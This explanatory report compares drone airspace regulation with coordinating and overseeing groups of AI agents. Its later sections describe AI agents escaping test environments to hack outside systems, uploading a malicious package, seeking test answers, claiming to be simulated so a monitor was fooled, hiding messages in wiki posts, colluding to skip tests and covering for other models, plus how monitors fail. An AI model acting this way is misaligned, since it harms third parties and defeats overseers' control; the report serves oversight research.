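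Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, reports that a separate FAA programme will examine flights in harder settings, namely at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

Gradual expansion limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, but only if each stage tests something new. Adding states where traffic is as light as it was around Dallas shows that more companies can join and follow the agreement, but it reveals little about what happens when several hundred drones an hour share one city. The FAA could set a traffic limit for each area and raise it only after the companies publish how often plans had to change and how often drones left their blocks.

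### The proposed US rules

The FAA published its proposal for routine BVLOS flights on 7 August 2025. Congress had given it 16 months from then, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the White House was still reviewing the rule on 3 December, so the details may change.

FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that under Part 108, which covers operators, lower-risk services such as parcel delivery and surveying would need a permit. Operators with larger, heavier or faster aircraft, or with bigger fleets, would need a certificate, which is harder to get. The FAA would approve the area for both. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* adds that operators would have to state roughly how many flights they plan each day and have procedures for when they lose contact with a drone. The FAA would evaluate,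 case by case, proposals to fly several drones at once.

Every operator would have an operations supervisor, responsible for complying with the rules and for the operation's overall safety. Autonomy Global notes that the supervisor would have to know the regulations, the company's policies and each aircraft's requirements. Flight coordinators would look after individual flights. So if a coordinator has too many drones to handle in a storm, the supervisor should have to explain the staffing.

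Part 146 would require suppliers to have their own certificates. Their services would include checking for possible collisions and making sure drones keep to their plans. This could bring live conformance monitoring, which the current network lacks, into routine use.

| | US now | Proposed US rules | European U-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In use | Under White House review on 3 December 2026 | In force since January 2023 |
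| Supplier's approval | Letter of acceptance | Certificate | Certificate |
| Where it applies | Where operators hold waivers or exemptions | Areas the FAA approves for each operator | Airspace a national government designates |
| Live conformance monitoring | Not part of the accepted service | Among the services suppliers could provide | Required where the national government decides |

AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, supports the new roles and the certificates for suppliers. But it wants the FAA to draw a clearer line between permits and certificates, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA's Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*.

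Lint, who works on regulation for the supplier SkyGrid, argues that without Part 146, operators would have to build their own data services or fly without certified ones. This is fair for certified services, but operators already rely on outside suppliers through the letters of acceptance. The stronger reason for Part 146 is that it would give the FAA direct authority over suppliers, instead of having it act mainly through the operators that use them.

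### Certificates without much traffic in Europe

Europe wrote its law first, and the main U-space regulation, Regulation 2021/664, has applied since January 2023. A national government assesses the risks in a piece of airspace and may then designate it as U-space. Drone operators there must use a certified supplier for four services: identifying drones over the network, providing information about airspace limits, authorizing flights and sharing traffic information. National authorities or the EU's aviation safety agency certify suppliers and can withdraw their certificates. Suppliers must report safety incidents and keep their operational records for at least 30 days.

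The regulation has no practical effect until a government designates some airspace, and few governments did so in the first years. The flights in A Coruña in December 2025, almost three years after the regulation took effect, were still research trials.

Technical disagreements probably contributed. At the Geneva event where Babiarz spoke, it was still quite uncertain how European operators and suppliers would share operational data. Autonomy Global's *Global Standards, Open Source, Risk and the Forging the New Digital Airspace* reports that participants at a later meeting in Zurich still saw shared protocols as the condition for safe growth. The Dallas companies had to solve this problem because their customers lived in the same suburbs. A certificate gives stronger legal protection than a letter of acceptance, but it produces no evidence about safety until flights begin.

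### Records, reports and withdrawal of approval

Once a service is running, oversight depends on what the supplier records. The FAA expects suppliers to keep all service data for at least 45 days and to hand it over within three business days of a request. They should timestamp every entry using the same time standard, so that investigators can put records from several companies in order. In a 2023 field test, the FAA and its partners tried out requests for historical data.

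Keeping records for forty-five days is enough after a crash, because everyone knows at once that they matter. That period may be too short for a problem nobody has noticed, such as unfair treatment of one supplier's customers, which might become visible only after months of comparison.

The FAA's routine reports would not fill this gap. The FAA's *Automated Data Service Provider (ADSP) Monthly Report User Guide* (2025) describes a form that suppliers complete after an operator has named them in its monthly report. If something goes wrong on 1 October, the operator files its report at the beginning of November, the FAA then sends the supplier a form, and the supplier may delete the October data as early as 15 November.

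The form covers only the radio or data link used to command the drone. The supplier states whether the link was as available, fast and reliable as its contract with the operator requires, so a supplier with an undemanding contract can easily report success. The supplier enters the permitted delay in decimal hours, which is an odd unit for such a link because one second is 0.00028 hours. The form has no questions about rejected plans, repeated checks or drones that left their blocks.

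ASTM requires suppliers to track how well each operator's flights keep to their plans. When an operator falls below the standard, the supplier has to notify the operator, but the FAA's criteria do not require the supplier to send the FAA a copy. Sending one would be an easy improvement.

The FAA also needs people to read the information it collects. It has already given one division overall responsibility for drones. In *Drone Normalization* (2026), its strategy up to 2030, it plans to create a specialist workforce of drone inspectors and focus on complex and higher-risk operations. Focusing on those operations makes sense for a small staff, but an operation that looks routine can depend on the same faulty software as a risky one.

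Withdrawing approval is the last resort. Currently, the FAA would presumably withdraw a supplier's letter of acceptance or change the permissions of the operators that rely on that supplier. Either step could ground companies that did nothing wrong, and the FAA would hesitate to take either one if the supplier served most of a city's flights. It therefore needs milder measures, such as limiting the number of flights or requiring the supplier to return to its previous software. Even after a withdrawal, the supplier's existing plans should stay in the DSS until every drone it serves has landed, because other drones could otherwise receive plans that cross those drones' paths.

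### What 8,000 clean flights can prove

The strongest evidence from real traffic is that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries without a reported conflict. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record is worth, called the rule of three. If each flight independently has a probability p of failure, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this equal to 5%:

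(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 8,000 flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 2,700. The true rate may be far lower, but the flights alone cannot show that. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million flights without a failure, or roughly 32 years at the two companies' rate of about 260 deliveries a day. A single failure would raise the number of flights needed to about 4.7 million.

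One failure per million flights is not a very strict target. If the US reaches a million drone flights a day, it would allow one failure every day. Whether this is acceptable depends on the failure. Two overlapping flight plans may do no harm, while a collision over a school might kill someone.

The Dallas record is probably weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Flights on the same afternoon share software and weather, so they are not independent. Many may also have had no other drone nearby. If only one flight in ten came close enough to another for deconfliction to matter, there were 800 useful tests, and the limit for those flights is about 1 in 270.

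Software updates make a clean record weaker evidence, because some of the flights were handled by earlier versions. If a supplier made a major change every 8,000 flights, no version's own record would ever be long enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 2,700. Most code stays the same between updates, so flights under earlier versions are still some evidence about the new one, but it is hard to say how much. Even a long record does not rule out a failure, as the British flight plan software processed more than 15 million plans before one stopped it.

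### Simulation, near misses and formal proofs

Simulation can supply the missing millions of flights and repeat them after every update, but it contains only the problems its designers put in. The simulations by Evans and colleagues left out software mistakes, so no number of simulated flights would have revealed a supplier that failed to check its own customers' plans against each other. Running the suppliers' real software inside the simulation would reveal more of these mistakes.

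Near misses are more common than collisions, so regulators can learn from them sooner. If one near miss in 1,000 ended in a collision, regulators could show that fewer than one flight in a million collides by showing that fewer than one in 1,000 has a near miss. That would take 3,000 flights without a near miss, instead of 3 million without a collision.

The ratio of collisions to near misses is hard to know. Two drones that drift towards each other in the wind will usually miss, but a software error that sends both to the same point at the same moment could turn almost every near miss into a collision. An update could introduce such an error, so a ratio measured before the update may be wrong afterwards.

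Drones also have nobody on board to report a near miss, so someone has to find it by comparing position records from both operators, which requires accurate clocks. At 15 metres per second, a two-second difference between two clocks shifts one drone's apparent position by 30 metres, enough to hide a near miss or make a safe pass look like one. The FAA rightly asks suppliers for test data on how well they synchronize their clocks.

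Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of counting flights. Engineers state a property precisely, for example that the DSS never accepts a plan with an outdated version number, and then try to prove that the software has this property for every possible input. This could have helped in the British case, where NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate names. An attempt to prove that the program did so would have failed, exposing the missing code.

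How useful a proof is depends on which property engineers choose to prove. In Jessen's simulation, the DSS correctly refused every outdated plan, but the airborne drone still ran out of time. So engineers would also have to require that every flight already in the air gets a decision within, say, 20 seconds. They could not prove this for the current design, and it would be better to learn that before a storm. Proofs suit the exchange of plans, which happens entirely in software. They help much less with gusts or faulty sensors, so simulation and near-miss records would still be necessary.

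### When both systems followed the rules

Two drones may collide even though both operators used approved software and followed every rule. In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (2025), a study for NASA, Lacher, Wing and colleagues examined who should answer for such a collision when aircraft keep themselves apart without a pilot or controller as backup. The study covers many types of aircraft, including small drones.

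Lacher and colleagues separate three ideas that people often confuse. Responsibility is the obligation to carry out a task, and authority is the power to make decisions. Software can take on both. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what someone did or failed to do, and they argue that it must stay with people or organizations. It also differs from liability, which courts decide when someone claims compensation.

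Accountability is explicit when a law or contract gives someone the power to demand an answer, and implicit when it depends on custom, as when pilots expect each other to follow the usual pattern around an airfield. In the NASA scheme, the operator is explicitly accountable to the regulator for keeping its aircraft separated. A supplier answers to the operator that hired it, and a supplier approved by the regulator also answers to the regulator. Aircraft repair companies already answer to both in this way.

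Responsibility for a collision is clear enough when somebody has broken a rule. But Lacher and colleagues hold that an operator has met its obligation as long as its aircraft follows the automated separation system's guidance. If both aircraft in a collision followed that guidance, neither operator has failed in its duty.

If the system follows its rules and an accident still happens, investigators should look at the people who decided that the rules were safe. Lacher and colleagues give a parallel from air traffic control. A controller is accountable for keeping aircraft the required distance apart, but someone else decided that this distance was enough. If an aircraft keeps the distance and wake turbulence from the one ahead still destabilizes it, investigators should examine the distance and how experts chose it.

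For drones, those people would be the industry committee that wrote the standard and the FAA officials who accepted it. The FAA answers to Congress, but the committee is only implicitly accountable to the public, so nobody has a clear power to make it explain itself. This gap matters because Jessen's simulation shows that interactions between compliant systems can cause harm.

Lacher and colleagues argue that when accountability seems to be shared, the job has not been divided finely enough, and that regulators should keep dividing it until each part has one accountable party. They do not apply this to the combined behaviour of all the suppliers, but that behaviour is one such part. The FAA could name an office to answer for it, with the power to get records from every supplier and change the rules. Investigators would then know whom to ask, and the office would have a reason to look for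 trouble before an accident.

### Can suppliers police themselves?

Critics can point to a good deal of self-regulation in the American system. Industry wrote the standard, and companies run the network under their own agreement. When suppliers apply, the FAA leaves cybersecurity and quality management to that agreement. Three of the first four companies with letters of acceptance were also drone operators. If Wing's flights strayed from their plans too often, for example, Wing would be responsible, as the supplier, for notifying itself as the operator. ANRA said in Sensors and Systems that it was the only supplier that did not belong to an operator, though two others, Airspace Link and OneSky, have since joined it.

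But competitors have good reasons to watch each other. A supplier that mishandles flight plans endangers its rivals' drones, and the rivals receive those plans and can spot an overlap. Every supplier has to pass the InterUSS tests, which are open source, so outsiders can inspect them. Few regulators could write and maintain such tests as quickly. The FAA can also demand records and refuse or withdraw a letter.

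This is convincing for conflicts between two suppliers, but not for conflicts between two customers of the same supplier, where no competitor has a reason to compare the plans. Most of the unresolved conflicts in NASA's field tests were of this kind. Competitors may also prefer to settle a problem quietly, since a scandal at one delivery company could damage them all.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on a company's own checks. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing, and after two fatal crashes, Congress changed the certification process in 2020.

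An independent check on drone suppliers would be much simpler than certifying an airliner. Checking whether two plans overlap takes only arithmetic, and suppliers already have to keep the data. Each month, the FAA or a contractor could collect every accepted plan for a few randomly chosen days and check for overlaps itself, including between plans from the same supplier. It could also compare the plans with the drones' recorded positions to find near misses. Suppliers would not know the days in advance, and inspectors would need to look only at flights where the independent results differed from the suppliers' own.

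## Coordinating AI agents through declared plans and shared records

An inspector can check drone flight plans with arithmetic because every plan describes the same airspace and uses the same clock. Inspectors could oversee AI agents in a similar way, but only if the agents can declare their plans in a form that software can compare.

Most AI agents are language models that can run code, edit files and search the web. In a multi-agent system, many of them share a task or an environment. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of about 10,000 agents that solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about 8.5 per second on average. Someone reading one message every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need more than three and a half years to read them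 all.

OpenAI's staff still steered the work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, then used a coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. Nobody had to follow the agents' messages to trust the answer, because proof-checking software verified it. The agents also belonged to one company and shared one goal. Most other work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so how agents coordinate matters more.

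### Where groups of agents go wrong

Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. According to *ToMAS* (2026), they found 14 kinds of failure, and most came from poor coordination or from how the task was specified rather than from weak models. In an earlier version of the study with far fewer runs, cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42% of failures came from the specification, 37% from agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and 21% from inadequate checks of the result. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

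In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Each agent worked in its own copy of the software and could message the other at any time. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. Messages helped them avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

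Those models are more than a year old, so 25% is a poor guide to what agents can do today. The difference between agreeing on where to work and agreeing on what the result should do is more lasting. Drone operators mostly need to agree on where and when to fly.

### What the drone method relies on

Strategic deconfliction depends on five conditions. Agents run by one organization meet more of them than agents with different owners do.

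| Condition | Agents run by one organization | Agents with different owners |
|---|---|---|
| Known participants | Yes, if it keeps a register | Often not |
| Truthful plans | Partly, since agents discover new work as they go | Less reliably, since an owner may gain by hiding a plan |
| Measurable definition of conflict | For edits to the same file or record, but not for most harm | The same |
| Shared index | Easy to provide | Only if the owners agree on one |
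| Common interest in avoiding collisions | Usually | Sometimes |

AI agents are harder to identify than drones because an owner can easily copy an agent thousands of times. Others can't recognize an agent by its behaviour either, since the same agent may respond differently to the same prompt (*AI Identity*, 2026). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking agents to a person or company that can answer for them, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The link could stay private until someone needs it for legal action. An agent's ID could also carry certificates stating which tools the agent may use and how much autonomy its owner has authorized.

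These IDs would let a system set limits per owner instead of per agent. Otherwise, an owner could get more than a fair share by creating extra agents, as a delivery company could by registering as several small ones to get more flight slots. But IDs work only if other parties recognize them. Chan and colleagues note that some other measures, such as tools for undoing an agent's actions, are useful even if few organizations adopt them.

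Agents are easier to control than aircraft in one respect. The DSS cannot stop a helicopter whose pilot has declared nothing, but an agent can affect shared files or databases only through its tools (*CoAgent*, 2026). Whoever controls those tools can refuse any action that lacks a valid ID and a declared plan. This is practical inside one company's systems but not across the internet, where nobody controls every tool.

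Agents can make false reports without intending to deceive. In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the combined code. Its partner could not have seen this before the code was combined. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of them to broken commitments. Agents therefore need to let each other inspect their actual work. A drone's position reports would allow this, because they would soon show any departure from its declared plan.

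A shared index is simple to run for one codebase, but agents with different owners keep much of their information private, which causes failures that don't occur within a single team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several, including an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs.

Common interest may be the hardest condition to meet. Delivery companies compete for customers, but none gains from a collision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to have identical goals mainly where one person or company deploys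 all of them. Most real interactions mix shared and opposing interests, as when one agent acts for a buyer and another for a seller.

### Ten agents and an online shop

Suppose ten coding agents maintain an online shop. A manager agent gives each one a task, and each declares which files it will change. A shared index stores these declarations and a version number for every file. To save its work, an agent must state which version it started from. The index rejects the save if that version is out of date, much as the DSS does with flight plans.

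| Agents | Their work | What the index does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | Both edit the checkout file, starting from version 12 | Accepts agent 3's save as version 13 and refuses agent 7's | Problem caught |
| 4 and 9 | Agent 4 makes the price file keep recent prices in memory; agent 9 adds a sale file that changes prices in the database | Accepts both | Customers see old prices |
| All ten | They build pages that show prices without tax, though the client wanted tax included | Accepts everything | Every page is wrong |
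| 2 and 5 | Agent 2 writes faulty payment code; agent 5 agrees to leave out the test that would expose it | Accepts both | The fault reaches customers |

The index works well for the checkout file. If each agent needed one of 100 files at random, at least two would need the same one 37% of the time. Overlaps would probably be more common in practice because many tasks involve the same few central files. The declarations let the manager schedule agents 3 and 7 one after the other. If it doesn't, the version check still stops agent 7 from overwriting agent 3's work.

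The price problem is adapted from Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. If the sale cuts a price from $100 to $80, the database has the new price but customers still see $100, because agent 9's code does not clear the stored price. Each change works alone, and the two combine without overlapping edits.

A stricter check would refuse a save if any file the agent had read had since changed, even if the agent was not editing that file. Suppose agent 9 read the price file before writing the sale code. If agent 4 saves first, the index refuses agent 9's save, and agent 9 can then take the stored prices into account. If agent 9 saves first, the index accepts both changes because agent 4 has never read the new sale file, and the check misses the problem.

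The stricter check would also refuse agent 9's save if agent 4 had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, even though that correction wouldn't affect the fact agent 9 relies on, that the shop reads prices directly from the database. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes the choice of condition to check as an open question for agents. Someone has to identify the fact each agent relies on, which is harder than comparing version numbers.

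Some agents never trigger a check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that reads a fault report and tells another agent what to do about it. If the report's author then corrects it, the instruction rests on outdated information, but the system has nothing to check because the first agent saved nothing.

The tax mistake is like entering the wrong delivery address for a drone. Every action matches the plan, and tests written from the same instructions will pass. Adding more agents to review the work may not help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticized each other's answers and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

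The two agents' perfect coordination on the payment code is a problem because both stay within their declared files, and nothing in the index distinguishes their agreement from ordinary teamwork. Someone independent has to write the tests or inspect what the tests leave out. Researchers are also developing methods to audit groups of agents for collusion, as in *Colosseum* (2026).

### What happens when agents declare their plans

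*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compared planning with late warnings. In the main test, one agent changed an invoice from dollars to cents and renamed the field containing the amount. Another agent, working in a separate copy of the code, had to write code that added up invoices. The changes combined cleanly, but the total was wrong if the second agent used the old field.

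With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs failed when the agents had no coordination, as did all those in which the second agent got a vague warning that a colleague might be changing something. All 15 succeeded when software planned the work in advance. Planning worked in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex and in three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Declared plans can therefore reveal some problems between different files if they also list what each task depends on. But Muku wrote those lists by hand, and generating them automatically from a task description is still an unsolved problem. The second agent could also see from the plan, but not from the warning, exactly what would change. A detailed warning might have worked nearly as well, but Muku did not test one.

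Agents also have to decide how much to claim. Nikolaev (2026) tested this in *Claim Plane* on 30 pairs of coding tasks, half of which were known to conflict. Each pair ran three times under each policy, and agents could not edit anything until software approved their declarations.

| Policy | Both tasks succeeded | Runs in which agents had to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 23% | 0% |
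| Broad declarations | 50% | 97% |
| Narrow declarations, extended when needed | 22% | 40% |
| Always one after the other | 50% | 100% |

Broad declarations more than doubled the success rate, but only by making nearly every pair take turns, including 93% of the pairs without a known conflict. Having agents always take turns did equally well. Narrow declarations allowed more parallel work, but the software blocked 46 of 90 runs when an agent tried to edit code it had not declared. In all but one of these, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it.

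Drone operators make a similar choice when they size their blocks, but they can measure how accurately their drones fly. A coding agent may not know which lines it needs until it has started, so it must be able to amend its plan quickly. Nikolaev's test used plans written once in advance, with no quick way to amend them for unexpected edits.

The version check from the online shop has also done well in tests. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that uses the stricter form of the check, covering every file an agent has read. When STORM refuses a save, it gives the agent the current text and a list of changes. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so two agents cannot keep making each other's work out of date, as the drone plans did in Jessen's simulation.

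Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 software projects with missing code, using teams of up to four agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents working in separate copies of the project and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, STORM passed more tests in total than a single agent but had a lower average per project.

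In this system, the average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 71% with up to two agents to 87% with up to eight. In a small CooperBench experiment, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. The tasks and models were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a larger group need not perform worse if the software gives every agent an up-to-date view of the work.

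Liu and colleagues acknowledge that version numbers do not catch when changes to different files break each other. With up to four agents, 91% of tasks covered only one file, but half still showed signs of depending on other work. Their agents therefore also left comments in the code explaining what each change was for.

It is unclear how often such hidden breakages happen in ordinary work. When Xia and colleagues built tasks around deliberate changes to real software, the combined code broke in 105 of 108 runs. An accurate description of the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But when they gave agents 417 pairs of real tasks from the same project's history, only one of 834 runs broke this way. Human developers had already reviewed the changes behind those tasks and may have removed most of the conflicts, so neither figure is a good estimate for new work by agents.

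A shared record can also prevent wasted effort. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested a signed log of which agent has claimed which task. The share of work that repeated another agent's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. Investigators could use the log to find agents that had waited too long for access to a file. In drone traffic, a count of conflicts would miss this kind of delay.

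Most of these researchers tested software they had built themselves, usually on small sets of coding tasks. Coding is also a favourable case because tests can show whether the combined result works. The experiments are good evidence that declaring plans and checking versions helps agents within one software project, but weak evidence that it helps agents that negotiate contracts or manage money.

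Permissions should not depend only on instructions. In Muku's five runs on a shared file, every agent obeyed an instruction to leave another agent's file alone, but Liu and colleagues found that agents frequently broke such instructions in more complicated projects. Software can block unauthorized saves without depending on the agent's cooperation.

### Do agents need traffic rules?

Chan and colleagues argue for shared rules by comparing agents with drivers. Training drivers improves safety, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and emergency lanes. Similarly, making each agent safer does not settle how it should deal with agents from other companies.

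Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with a traffic rule. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Either rule would have worked if both copies had followed it. The researchers deliberately created the mismatch in an old model, so the experiment shows how such failures arise but not how common they are.

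The objection is that AI agents have no measure of distance that would show which pairs can't harm each other. Two drones can collide only if they are in the same place at the same time, so the DSS can ignore almost every pair of flights in the country. With agents, any pair could matter, and there are 45 pairs among ten agents and about 50 million among 10,000. Xia and colleagues add that three changes may fail together even if every pair of them works.

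The same action can also be harmless or disastrous depending on its purpose. Deleting a thousand customer records may be required by a privacy law, or it may destroy a company's accounts. A flight plan contains nearly all the information another drone needs, but a list of files or permitted tools omits most of what determines whether an agent does harm.

This objection shows that traffic rules have limits, but it doesn't justify doing without them. Organizations can create boundaries where none exist naturally, for example by giving each agent its own files, a spending limit and access to only some customers' records. *GURU* has a rules engine that can veto an action before it reaches any equipment. This works because engineers can state the limits it enforces in physical units. A spending limit is just as easy to check, but a rule against treating customers unfairly is harder.

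*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that very capable AI may first emerge from many limited agents working together, so it proposes putting a boundary around entire networks of agents. The proposal combines rules for markets between agents, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The markets would be cut off from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), suggests that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed environment first.

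Insulation limits the damage agents can do without anyone having to predict every harmful combination. But Tomašev and colleagues also want people to verify outputs such as payments and code before these take effect outside the insulated system. That would work for a few important decisions, but with thousands of agents, people would again face the problem of approving every action. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that tracing accountability through a large network is difficult and that central oversight may be impossible.

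Declared plans are most useful when people can define exactly what counts as a conflict in advance. A company could use them to prevent overlapping edits, duplicate payments or two agents booking the same room. A count of zero conflicts is not evidence that the agents did no harm. To check for harm, the company needs to test the combined result, as Xia and colleagues did by running the same tests on each change alone and then on both together.

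## Monitoring and stopping AI agents that work faster than their overseers

Tests can show whether code from ten agents works together, but much of what agents do has no such test. A company that asks agents to investigate a supplier may get more material than its staff can read, some of it beyond their expertise. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways that people, often with help from AI, supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

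Judging work can be easier than producing it. An AI assistant can look for mistakes, so that a person only has to decide whether each criticism is right. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If they disagree about whether a 300-page contract allows early cancellation, the judge may need to read only the clauses they quote. People can also chain checkers together, so that a weak but trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one.

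### How oversight weakens as the ability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one model was the overseer and another tried to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

G is the overseer's rating at the game, and H is its opponent's. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

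The researchers then compared skill at each game with general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. From this they calculated how often the best possible chain of checkers would succeed against a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
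| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a fictional scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best of the games, but a judge can be right half the time by guessing, which almost never works in the other games.

A chain of overseers can help when the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer is 400 points better at the game than an opponent of equal general ability, and both gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer loses that advantage and wins 50% of the time. If the overseer instead checks an intermediate model halfway between them in ability, and that model checks the opponent, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Because every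 check in a chain must succeed, a single check works best in games that favour the opponent.

Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results for chains. The models are also old, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. In the coding game, more capable models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. The percentages are therefore rough, and the differences between the games are more useful. In most of the debates, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained little, which is encouraging. But this assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

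Oversight also has to succeed again with each new generation of AI. If each attempt fails with probability p and there is a new attempt every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t ÷ τ)

If each generation has a 10% chance of failure and a new one arrives every six months, the chance of having had no failure falls to one half in a little over three years. This calculation treats any failure as permanent, which is pessimistic if people can still switch the system off.

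### What an AI monitor measures

Debates suit questions that can wait for an answer, but an agent that can send messages or run code also needs supervision while it works. Developers use AI monitors that read the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious.

| | Conformance monitoring of drones | Live AI monitor | Later review of an agent's records |
|---|---|---|---|
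| What it checks | Position against the declared plan | The next action against a description of misconduct | The whole run against a description of misconduct |
| When it reacts | After the drone has left its plan | Before the action takes effect | Hours to months later |
| What can mislead it | A wrong position from the drone | Steps that look harmless one at a time | The agent's own account of what it is doing |

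A drone monitor can calculate whether a drone is inside its block of airspace, but a monitor for AI agents has to make a judgement, because the same action can be ordinary work or an attack. Unlike a gust of wind that hits a drone, however, an agent's actions pass through software first, so the monitor can stop one before it does any harm.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a live monitor that responds if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who has time to investigate because the software has already stopped the agent.

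### Break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic built that monitor after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and one incident from January went unnoticed until at least August.

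In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

Anthropic later ran its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The hacking safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, and the safeguards in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards also caught two, but it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

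Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate. The test was also easy for the live monitors, because Anthropic built them in response to these incidents. The failure with Mythos 5 is more informative. A conformance monitor fails in the same way when it accepts a false position from a faulty receiver. For Mythos 5, network records would have been a better check, because they show which addresses a model contacted regardless of what it wrote about them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor thinking, actions and network activity together.

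An AI model used to watch another may make the same misjudgement if the two had similar training, just as identical backups can fail in the same way. In tests, Anthropic has also found models protecting another model or mislabelling a record of that model's behaviour.

Other organizations have sometimes provided the independent check. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside computers over five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It targeted Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI models.

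In another case involving many agents, a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left the posts to communicate with each other during a web research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time could easily miss the significance of a few wiki posts.

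### More alerts than people can review

Misconduct is rare among an agent's actions, so AI monitors have the same false-alarm problem as drone monitors. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. This figure is only a rough guide to how rare misconduct is, and it leaves out any cases the monitoring missed.

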